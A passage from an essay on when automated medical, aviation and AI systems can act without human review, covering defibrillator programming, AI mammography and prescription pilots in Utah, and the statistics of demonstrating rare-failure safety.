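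"Therapy" here includes bursts of pacing as well as shocks. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes the improvement as a fall in inappropriate shocks, but much of it was a fall in unneeded pacing.

The evidence on deaths is good for the high-rate setting and weaker for the delayed one. If the high-rate setting made no difference, a split of 34 deaths to 16 or wider would occur by chance about once in 100 trials. The difference between 34 and 21 could plausibly be due to chance. The trial was also designed to count inappropriate therapy, with deaths as a secondary measure. Still, deaths and fainting did not increase in the two slower groups, as would be expected if waiting were as dangerous as doctors had feared.

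Waiting helps because many fast rhythms stop by themselves. Auto GCAS waits partly so that the pilot can act first, but an ICD has nobody to wait for, so its extra seconds serve only to improve the decision. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms in exchange for patients as a group living longer.

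A later trial, ADVANCE III, lengthened the detection rule from 18 fast beats out of 24 to 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 beats take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds. The longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks without making patients faint more often.

Newer figures are much lower than those from MADIT II. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* cites a rate of 7 percent of patients over four years with modern programming. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. In that registry, 2 percent of patients a year received inappropriate therapy and 3.5 percent received appropriate therapy, and no deaths were attributed to the high threshold.

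Those rates can go into the model used earlier for automatic braking. The patient has no chance of responding in time, so automatic treatment is worthwhile if 3.5 × the harm of leaving a dangerous rhythm untreated exceeds 2 × the harm of an unneeded treatment. It would stop being worthwhile only if an unneeded shock did at least 1.75 times as much harm as an untreated dangerous rhythm. Some of the "appropriate" treatments were for rhythms that would have ended anyway, which weakens the case for automatic treatment, but an unneeded shock is painful and only occasionally lethal.

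*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* also raises the possibility of asking the patient to confirm through a phone app. Some patients stay conscious during a fast ventricular rhythm and could say that they feel well. The defibrillator would still have to deliver the shock if it got no answer, because an unconscious patient can't respond.

Not everyone who could benefit from the better settings has them. Many people carry devices that doctors implanted and programmed before the trials, and someone has to change the settings on each one.

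### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

Breast screening lacks radiologists rather than time. Standard practice in Europe is for two radiologists to read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of the second readings.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

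ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the number of readings fell by 44 percent. Since the usual method takes two readings per woman, nearly nine women in ten must have had one reader instead of two. AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, 29 percent more than the 262 found with the usual method.

The method could find more cancers and still be unsafe, because a radiologist working alone could also miss more of the dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, in the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other.

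ecancer presents this as a 12 percent reduction, which is more than the trial can support. The two rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 11 between numbers of that size. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and they did.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom it correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups, according to epocrates. The sensitivity figure needs some care. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

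338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%, against 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been harder to treat by the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman, but detecting either kind raises the sensitivity. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 against 59, which suggests that part of the gain was real, and later screening rounds should show how much.

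MASAI is good evidence for removing one of the two checks in a programme like Sweden's, but not for removing both. The remaining radiologist saw the software's score, so the reading was not independent of the software. A low score could lead the radiologist to look more quickly at a mammogram that nobody else would read. The interval cancers suggest this did little harm overall. But the radiologists in the trial were fairly experienced, and most had learned the job before such scores existed.

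### Software that gives the result itself

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before the patient notices anything. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which screens for this damage and was the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease.

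Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the software, reported the main trial with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 patients at 10 primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre. The software detected 87.2 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others. Nearly a quarter of the patients had disease this severe, so about one "all clear" in 23 was wrong.

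A specialist sees every patient the software refers, but nobody checks the patients it clears until their next screening. This is tolerable mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly and the test is repeated. Many diabetics also miss their eye examinations, and for them the realistic alternative to the software is no screening.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it rates an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and it leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8 percent of all the X-rays, and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, which gives a sensitivity of 99.1 percent.

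The sensitivity makes the tool look a little safer than it is. Of the 130 X-rays it would have cleared, 10 were abnormal, although only one of those had a critical finding. In their original reports, the radiologists had mentioned an abnormality in 72.3 percent of the abnormal cases. Radiologists often leave out old or harmless findings, so this figure probably understates their skill. A tool conservative enough to work alone still left more than nine-tenths of the X-rays to people.

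### The Utah prescription pilots

A pilot program in Utah is meant to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor's check. The chatbot, built by the company Doctronic, can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Patients verify their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

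Automating prescription renewals is meant to reduce doctors' workload. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, points out that renewing a prescription by e-mail is unpaid work for an already overloaded doctor, and that many long-term prescriptions hardly change. Mello concludes that the pilot deserves serious analysis.

The legal basis for the renewals is Utah's promise not to enforce certain state rules. Utah lets a state office suspend particular requirements for companies testing AI. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not treat the renewals as unlawful practice or discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. A prescription can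 therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never dealt with the patient. The agreement leaves patients' right to sue intact and does not waive federal law.

It is unclear whether federal law allows the pilot. Doctronic regards its software as practising medicine. States regulate medical practice, while the FDA regulates medical devices. The company would not tell reporters whether it had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

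The approved list has about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances and injections. Most are low-risk, but the list also includes blood thinners such as apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, for which a mistaken renewal can be fatal.

The agreement removes the doctor's check in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
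- For the next 1,000, a doctor looks at every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors look at 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The pilot started in January 2026 and was still in its first phase in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Until then, a doctor had authorised every renewal. Fierce Healthcare also reports that doctors will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement requires.

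In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. So for every 100 requests, the first doctor questioned six or seven of the software's recommendations, and the second doctor did not support about two of those either. In the second phase, such renewals would reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

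The 97 percent figure is biased in the software's favor. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the score. Second doctors would probably have questioned some of the approved renewals too, if they had reviewed them. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. They judged each case on the information the software had collected, so they could easily overlook a question it had failed to ask.

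The software sent the other 28 percent of cases to doctors, who called 31 percent of these referrals overly cautious. One of the company's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save doctors more time, but the agreement figures come from the cautious version, so the company would have to measure agreement again after loosening it.

State officials are encouraged but have reservations. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, says that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, and that officials removed one drug from the list and began an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the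 software had found weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. With a few hundred patients, the pilot is also too small to reveal a rare but deadly mistake.

The state's doctors had no say before the launch. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce defended the pilot the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the two sides have since formed a working group. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined the open question of whether the software should have to see the patient's existing health record. The later presentation lists stronger requirements on records among the improvements.

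In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello warned of scope creep, in which approval for one use of AI quickly leads to wider ones. By September 2026, Utah had moved from renewals to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's software prescribes acne creams and gels to adults. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the issued prescriptions daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

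The software can only choose among treatments that doctors have approved in advance, and it does not cover pills or severe acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, questions whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review, a federal requirement that a state can't waive. Utah officials have about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

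### What doctors still check

| System | What takes effect without review | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Every shock | The settings, in advance |
| MASAI breast screening | Nothing; most mammograms lose one of two readings | Whether to call the woman back |
| IDx-DR eye screening | Every screening result | Diagnosis and treatment of referred patients |
| ChestLink | Reports on X-rays it rates as clearly normal | All other X-rays |
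| Doctronic, first phase | Nothing | Every renewal |
| Doctronic, later phases | Renewals the software approves | Cases it refers, and a look back at some or all of the others |
| Nolla, after the first 100 patients | First prescriptions for mild or moderate acne | A look back at all of them, later a sample |

Only IDx-DR removed an existing kind of review from the whole decision about whether to refer a patient. With ChestLink and in the later phases of the Doctronic pilot, doctors still handle doubtful cases. Checking prescriptions afterward can stop a bad one from continuing, but it is not review, because the patient may already have taken the drug.

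### When a doctor's check makes the result worse

All of these systems could be useful without outperforming doctors. The case for removing review is stronger when the AI is more accurate than the person checking it, because that person will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let a randomly chosen half use the chatbot GPT-4 along with their usual references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent for doctors with the chatbot and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, and so also did better than the doctors who could use it.

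But those doctors used the chatbot as a reference and were not checking its decisions, so the trial did not directly test review. In a 2025 trial by the same group, 92 doctors answered questions on how to treat patients. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 points, to roughly what GPT-4 scored alone. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and current models would probably do better alone.

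A short calculation shows when review helps. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly changes. Review raises accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 4 percent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the doctor corrects 5 answers in 100 and spoils 3.6. If the AI improves to 95 percent and the doctor's rates stay the same, the doctor corrects 2.5 and spoils 3.8. Review then adds more errors than it removes, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

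Doctors may also correct fewer errors than this example assumes. In a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists tended to accept the computer's suggestions, as the Patriot crews did. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, about 80 percent of ratings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5 percent of the time and inexperienced ones 19.8 percent.

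Reviewers can lose skill as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before its introduction. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, doctors kept as a safeguard may have become worse at the task by the time the AI fails.

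### Test cases, rare diseases and responsibility

The written cases in such trials make the AI's work easier because someone has already examined the patient, decided what matters and described it clearly. In a clinic, a patient may forget to mention a drug or play down a symptom, and a doctor can notice that the patient looks ill. The Utah software has to collect its own information, so a high score on written cases is weak evidence of how well it handles renewals. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its software and clinicians chose matching treatment plans 99.2 percent of the time. These were real patients, but choosing treatment for an urgent complaint is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

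Average accuracy can also hide failures on rare diseases. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, software that always misses it loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The formula above has the same weakness, because it counts all mistakes equally. In the example with the better AI, review introduces 3.8 errors for every 2.5 it corrects, but it would still be worthwhile if the corrected errors were, on average, more than about 1.5 times as harmful as the new ones. A doctor who catches a missed cancer and orders a few unnecessary blood tests can lower the accuracy score and still help patients.

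Sending only doubtful cases to a doctor avoids much of this dilemma, because the doctor has fewer chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one and more time for each case. But this works only if the software can identify the doubtful cases. When a rare disease resembles a common one, the software may give a confident wrong answer that no doctor will check. Reviewing a random sample of the confident answers would catch some of these errors, so Utah has a good reason to keep the sampling in its agreement.

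The objection about responsibility applies however accurate the AI is. Fortune (2026) quotes John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, as saying that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions". Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Mello says the courts have not settled whether a company has the same responsibility when its AI renews one. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

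A patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal needs someone to hold accountable, but whoever is accountable need not have checked the decision beforehand. The company behind IDx-DR accepted liability for its software's results, which also gave it a financial reason to find errors. A doctor who is only the named prescriber on a Utah renewal has much less opportunity to prevent an error.

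## What a good safety record can show about failures nobody has seen

Utah's prescription pilot starts with 250 patients. Even if none of them is harmed, the true risk per patient could be as high as 1 in 83. That figure comes from a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* trials with no failure, the failure rate is very probably below 3 ÷ *n*. The rule also applies to flight hours and miles.

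### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails at a constant average rate and each failure is independent of the others. Then

chance of no failures in *n* hours = *e*^(−rate × *n*)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent when rate × *n* is about 3. A machine with a failure rate above 3 ÷ *n* would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a record, so statisticians call 3 ÷ *n* the 95 percent upper bound. This is a limit rather than an estimate, so a machine with 1,000 clean hours might fail once in 400 hours or never.

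A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this from a clean record alone would take about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. The world's jet airliners fly a little over 75 million hours a year, according to Katz and colleagues, so the whole fleet would need about 40 years, provided every aircraft had the same system and it never changed.

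The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems, so its total risk is higher than that of any one system.

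### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, looked for a way around these numbers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

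One possible shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

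Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it did not.

Another shortcut is redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and the computer goes by the majority, the system fails only when two versions are wrong together. If the versions fail independently and each has a one-in-a-million chance of error, that happens about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to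 make mistakes on the same ones.

Testing may not reveal how often separate versions of a program fail together. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of continuous testing would have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would rate the system more than 300 times safer than it is.

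Littlewood and Strigini also ask how long a clean record can be expected to last. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system,

chance of *t* more hours without failure = *n* ÷ (*n* + *t*)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. Confidence that it will run for a billion hours without failing must therefore come mostly from evidence other than testing, such as the simplicity of the design or the record of similar products. That evidence is limited too. If all ten products built with a development method have succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11-in-12 chance of success.

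Regulators have known about this gap for decades. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the A320 software it had certified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the aviation software standard gives no guidance on some methods of predicting reliability because their results are not trustworthy enough. Certification relies instead on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini do not consider enough to support claims this strong.

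One suggestion is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so reactors needed separate protection systems to provide any further reliability. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, and running that many trials is feasible.

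### Adding other evidence to the test record

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with what engineers already have reason to believe. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as 90 percent confidence that the design meets its target. It then uses whichever full set of probabilities consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

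Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is at least that safe. With a clean record, the conservative result is approximately

odds that the car is safe enough = prior odds × *e*^(*n* × (*p* − *g*))

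where *n* is the number of miles, *p* the human death rate and *g* the designers' goal, here 100 times lower. Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90 percent, or 9 to 1, needs 69 million miles. One who starts at 10 percent needs 476 million.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the prior confidence, which has to come from real evidence. A simple, separately checked emergency-stop system in a car might justify 90 percent confidence, but a manufacturer's enthusiasm does not.

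An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence needs about 186 million miles without a death to show a death rate a little over a third of the human one. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a single death raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles. The increase is so large because the calculation assumes the least favourable case, in which the car is either almost perfect or unsafe. An almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death suggests that the car is unsafe.

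In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) dropped the assumption that test results are independent and found that a long run of successes can eventually lower an assessor's confidence if it was too low at the start. A plausible reason is that unbroken success can also mean the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions.

### What the F-16 record proves

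Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force F-16s flew roughly 5 million hours and 34 of them hit the ground, a rate of about 7 such crashes per million hours. In later years the fleet flew around 200,000 hours a year. If aircraft with Auto GCAS flew two-thirds of those hours, their eight years without a controlled flight into terrain amount to about a million hours.

At the old rate, the chance of a million hours without a crash would be about 1 in 1,000. The rule of three puts the new rate below 3 per million hours. The record therefore shows that these crashes have become less than half as common, provided that the flying itself did not become safer for other reasons. It cannot confirm the 98 percent reduction that the designers aimed for. That would take about 22 million hours without a crash, or about 165 years at this pace.

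The benefit was provable within a decade because F-16s used to crash so often. The safer people already are, the longer a new system must run without an accident to show that it is no worse:

| Accident | Present or earlier rate | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 flown into the ground, 1992–2004 | About 7 per million hours | About 440,000 hours |
| Mid-air collision, US light aircraft | 1 per 4 million hours | 12 million hours |
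| Road death, United States, 2013 | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Mid-air collision, jet airliners | 1 per 650 million hours | About 2 billion hours |

A system that takes over from people who rarely have accidents needs far more evidence of its safety than one that prevents frequent accidents, even if the two systems are equally good. When accidents are already rare, a serious new danger could double the accident rate before anyone had enough data to be sure.

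### Counting rescues and counting harm

A rescue system can succeed only in an emergency, so engineers measure its success per emergency, and they can stage emergencies to test it. Auto GCAS completed 1,670 automatic recoveries in its test programme without a failure, which puts its failure rate under those conditions below about 1 in 560. The 12 reported rescues in service are weaker statistical evidence. Even if those were the only emergencies the system faced, its true success rate could be as low as 78 percent. But the rescued pilots were not expecting an emergency, and no test flight can fully reproduce that.

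Engineers have to measure induced accidents against every hour of ordinary operation, because a faulty system can cause one whenever it is switched on. They also cannot test for a fault they have not thought of. If Auto GCAS caused no accident in its million hours, the rate of induced accidents could still be as high as 3 per million hours, almost half the old rate of ground collisions. Showing that the system almost never causes harm takes millions of hours, although a few hundred test runs can show that a rescue usually works.

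The two counts also differ in how certain they are. Investigators know after a crash that the system failed to prevent it, but after an intervention they have to work out what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Analysts can estimate what would have happened from the data recorded just before the intervention, but the estimate depends on their model of how other drivers would have behaved.

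Many records do not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad describe an invented log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only "four failures", it would look the same as one in which all four were misses. Salako and Muhammad show that assessments based on such records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

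### What an average hides

The rule of three treats each hour as a separate trial. But machines that share software, chips or satellite signals can fail together, and a large fleet provides less evidence about such failures than its hours suggest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a solar storm strong enough to disable a widely used chip comes once in 20 years on average. In five years, 6,000 aircraft would fly almost 90 million hours, and the chance that no such storm came in that time would be 78 percent. In that case, the rule would put the failure rate below 1 in 29 million hours, yet the next storm could affect hundreds of aircraft on the same day. For a common-cause failure, the number of trials is the number of times the cause has occurred, which may be zero.

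A record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers have no general way to predict the difference. A clean record over 100 million miles in dry, sunny cities doesn't show how safely a car drives on snow.

Software updates weaken the record in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives a new version of its software. If engineers are certain that the update made nothing worse, the old miles count in full. If they are 99 percent confident, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the original needed, because the original started with strong evidence about its own design, while the new version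 is supported only by a fairly weak belief that it is no worse. When Airbus released the L104 software, decades of safe A320 flying were poor evidence about its new functions.

The operators' skill can change too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system fails once in 100,000 hours and skilled operators recover from 99 percent of the failures. The accident rate is then one in 10 million hours. If the operators lose practice and recover from only 90 percent, the rate rises to one in a million hours, although the machine is as reliable as before. The good record dates from the years when operators still had the skill, so it overstates the safety of the system they now supervise. Because failures are rare, the decline could go on for years before it showed up in the accident figures.

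### How engineers validated aircraft collision avoidance

TCAS and its successor ACAS X faced all these problems, since mid-air collisions are far too rare to serve as a test. Katz and colleagues describe how their developers built up evidence from several sources:

1. **A model of encounters.** Researchers collected nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States and found the occasions when aircraft came close to each other. From these they built a statistical model that generates realistic new encounters.
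2. **A more frequent event to count.** They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these is an actual collision.
3. **Simulation with and without the system.** Running the same encounters both ways gives the risk ratio and removes the guesswork about what would have happened otherwise, at least inside the model.
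4. **A search for failures.** A learning program looks for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near collision.
5. **Flight tests.** The team flew 279 scripted encounters with the airliner version of ACAS X and used the results to correct the simulator as well as the system.
6. **Ordinary flying.** Nine months of operation across the United States showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software still needed changes.

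Plain simulation would be too slow for the rarest events. If one encounter in a billion leads to a near collision, engineers would have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate that rate. They can instead generate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and give each one less weight in the result. If the simulator produces a certain encounter 1,000 times too often, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of an encounter.

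Simulation can measure rare combinations of known events, but it cannot produce an event that is missing from its model. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper and accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a wrong answer.

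Safety agencies keep checking collision-avoidance systems after they are installed. Each time TCAS or ACAS X tells a pilot to climb or descend, it also broadcasts the details, which the agencies collect. These reports showed how TCAS produced needless alerts in busy airspace, and the designers of ACAS X used this information to reduce them. Because warnings are much more common than collisions, the agencies can find a problem before anyone dies.

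Near misses are a less reliable guide to the accident rate. Zhao and colleagues warn against judging a self-driving car by how often its safety driver takes over. Engineers may fix the common, harmless causes of takeovers but not the rare, lethal ones, so takeovers fall steeply while deaths hardly change.

### Fault injection and independent monitors

Engineers can also create faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. They feed a system false sensor readings, cut its power or corrupt its memory and watch what it does. A condition that would arise once in 100 million flight hours can then occur thousands of times a day. Such tests could have exposed the flaw behind Qantas 72 and shown Boeing what the 737 MAX crews would face. The tests show what happens after a fault, but engineers need other data to estimate how often the fault occurs, and they can test only the faults they think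 of.

An independent monitor limits the harm from faults that nobody thought of. In one design that Salako and Muhammad describe, a main system proposes how the car should move, a checker accepts or rejects each proposal, and a fallback takes over after a rejection, for example by stopping the car safely. If the main system makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those, a dangerous proposal gets through once in 10 million hours. Testing that rate directly would take 30 million hours without a failure, while testing the parts separately would take 30,000 hours for the main system and 3,000 staged dangers for the checker.

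The benefit of a checker depends on it and the main system failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined. If both use the same camera, low sun will blind both. It helps to give the checker different sensors and a much simpler task, such as measuring whether the road ahead is clear. The checker can also reject safe proposals, so the count of induced accidents should include those caused by its false alarms.

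Manufacturers can limit the remaining risk by expanding slowly. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small fleet operates first and its safe miles justify a somewhat larger one. At each stage, the manufacturer only has to show that the next stage is an acceptable risk, so it doesn't need to support a claim about a billion hours at the outset.

### When the system is learned

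Training a learned system adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the individual rules, so engineers cannot inspect the logic line by line. Zhao and colleagues note that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining confidence in a system before use. Engineers must therefore rely more on operational testing, the method least able to establish very low failure rates.

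ACAS X takes its decisions from a large numerical table that a computer optimised, and researchers have compressed the table into neural networks. Verification software can still prove certain properties of these networks for every possible input, for instance that a network always advises a climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. This is feasible because the networks receive only a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude and the rates of climb. A camera image, by contrast, contains millions of values, and no engineer can specify in terms of pixels what counts as a pedestrian.

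Testers of ordinary machinery also assume that similar conditions produce similar results, so they expect a bridge that holds 40 tonnes to hold 39. This assumption already fails for conventional software, and recent tests suggest that it fails for large AI models in ways that are hard to anticipate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers tested 18 models and asked each model every question six times.

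The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, and the same five models averaged 86 percent. Randomly scattered errors would have given about 60 percent, so the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

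For safety testing, the pattern within the families is more worrying than the average. When one of the top 12 models failed any variant in a family, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time, so passing three variants was weak evidence that a model would pass the fourth. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports similar instability in 15 models that answered 2,365 easy science questions under 32 combinations of wording, answer order and number of worked examples. A single combination was a noisy measure of which questions were difficult for a model.

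Different models also failed on the same questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and they rarely failed the other three. An engineer who used one model to check another would have had little protection on that variant, even if the models came from rival companies.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. It also does not show that people are more reliable. Human volunteers correctly answered 91 percent of the final questions they saw, a lower score than the best models got, and nobody tested them repeatedly on close variants. But people did worst on mathematics and logic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. A person may therefore catch mistakes that a second model would repeat, even if the person makes more mistakes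 overall.

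## Would AI that outperforms people lead to the removal of human review?

An organisation that looks only at average scores may conclude that a less accurate human reviewer gets in the way. One argument predicts that human review will disappear first in work where mistakes kill:

1. Tests show that AI makes fewer serious mistakes than people at a life-critical task.
2. The more lives depend on the task, the more harm each human mistake does, including the mistakes people make when they wrongly overrule the AI.
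3. Organisations therefore remove human review first where the stakes are highest.
4. The tests cover known kinds of failure, so nobody counts the new kinds until they have done harm.

### How higher stakes change the calculation

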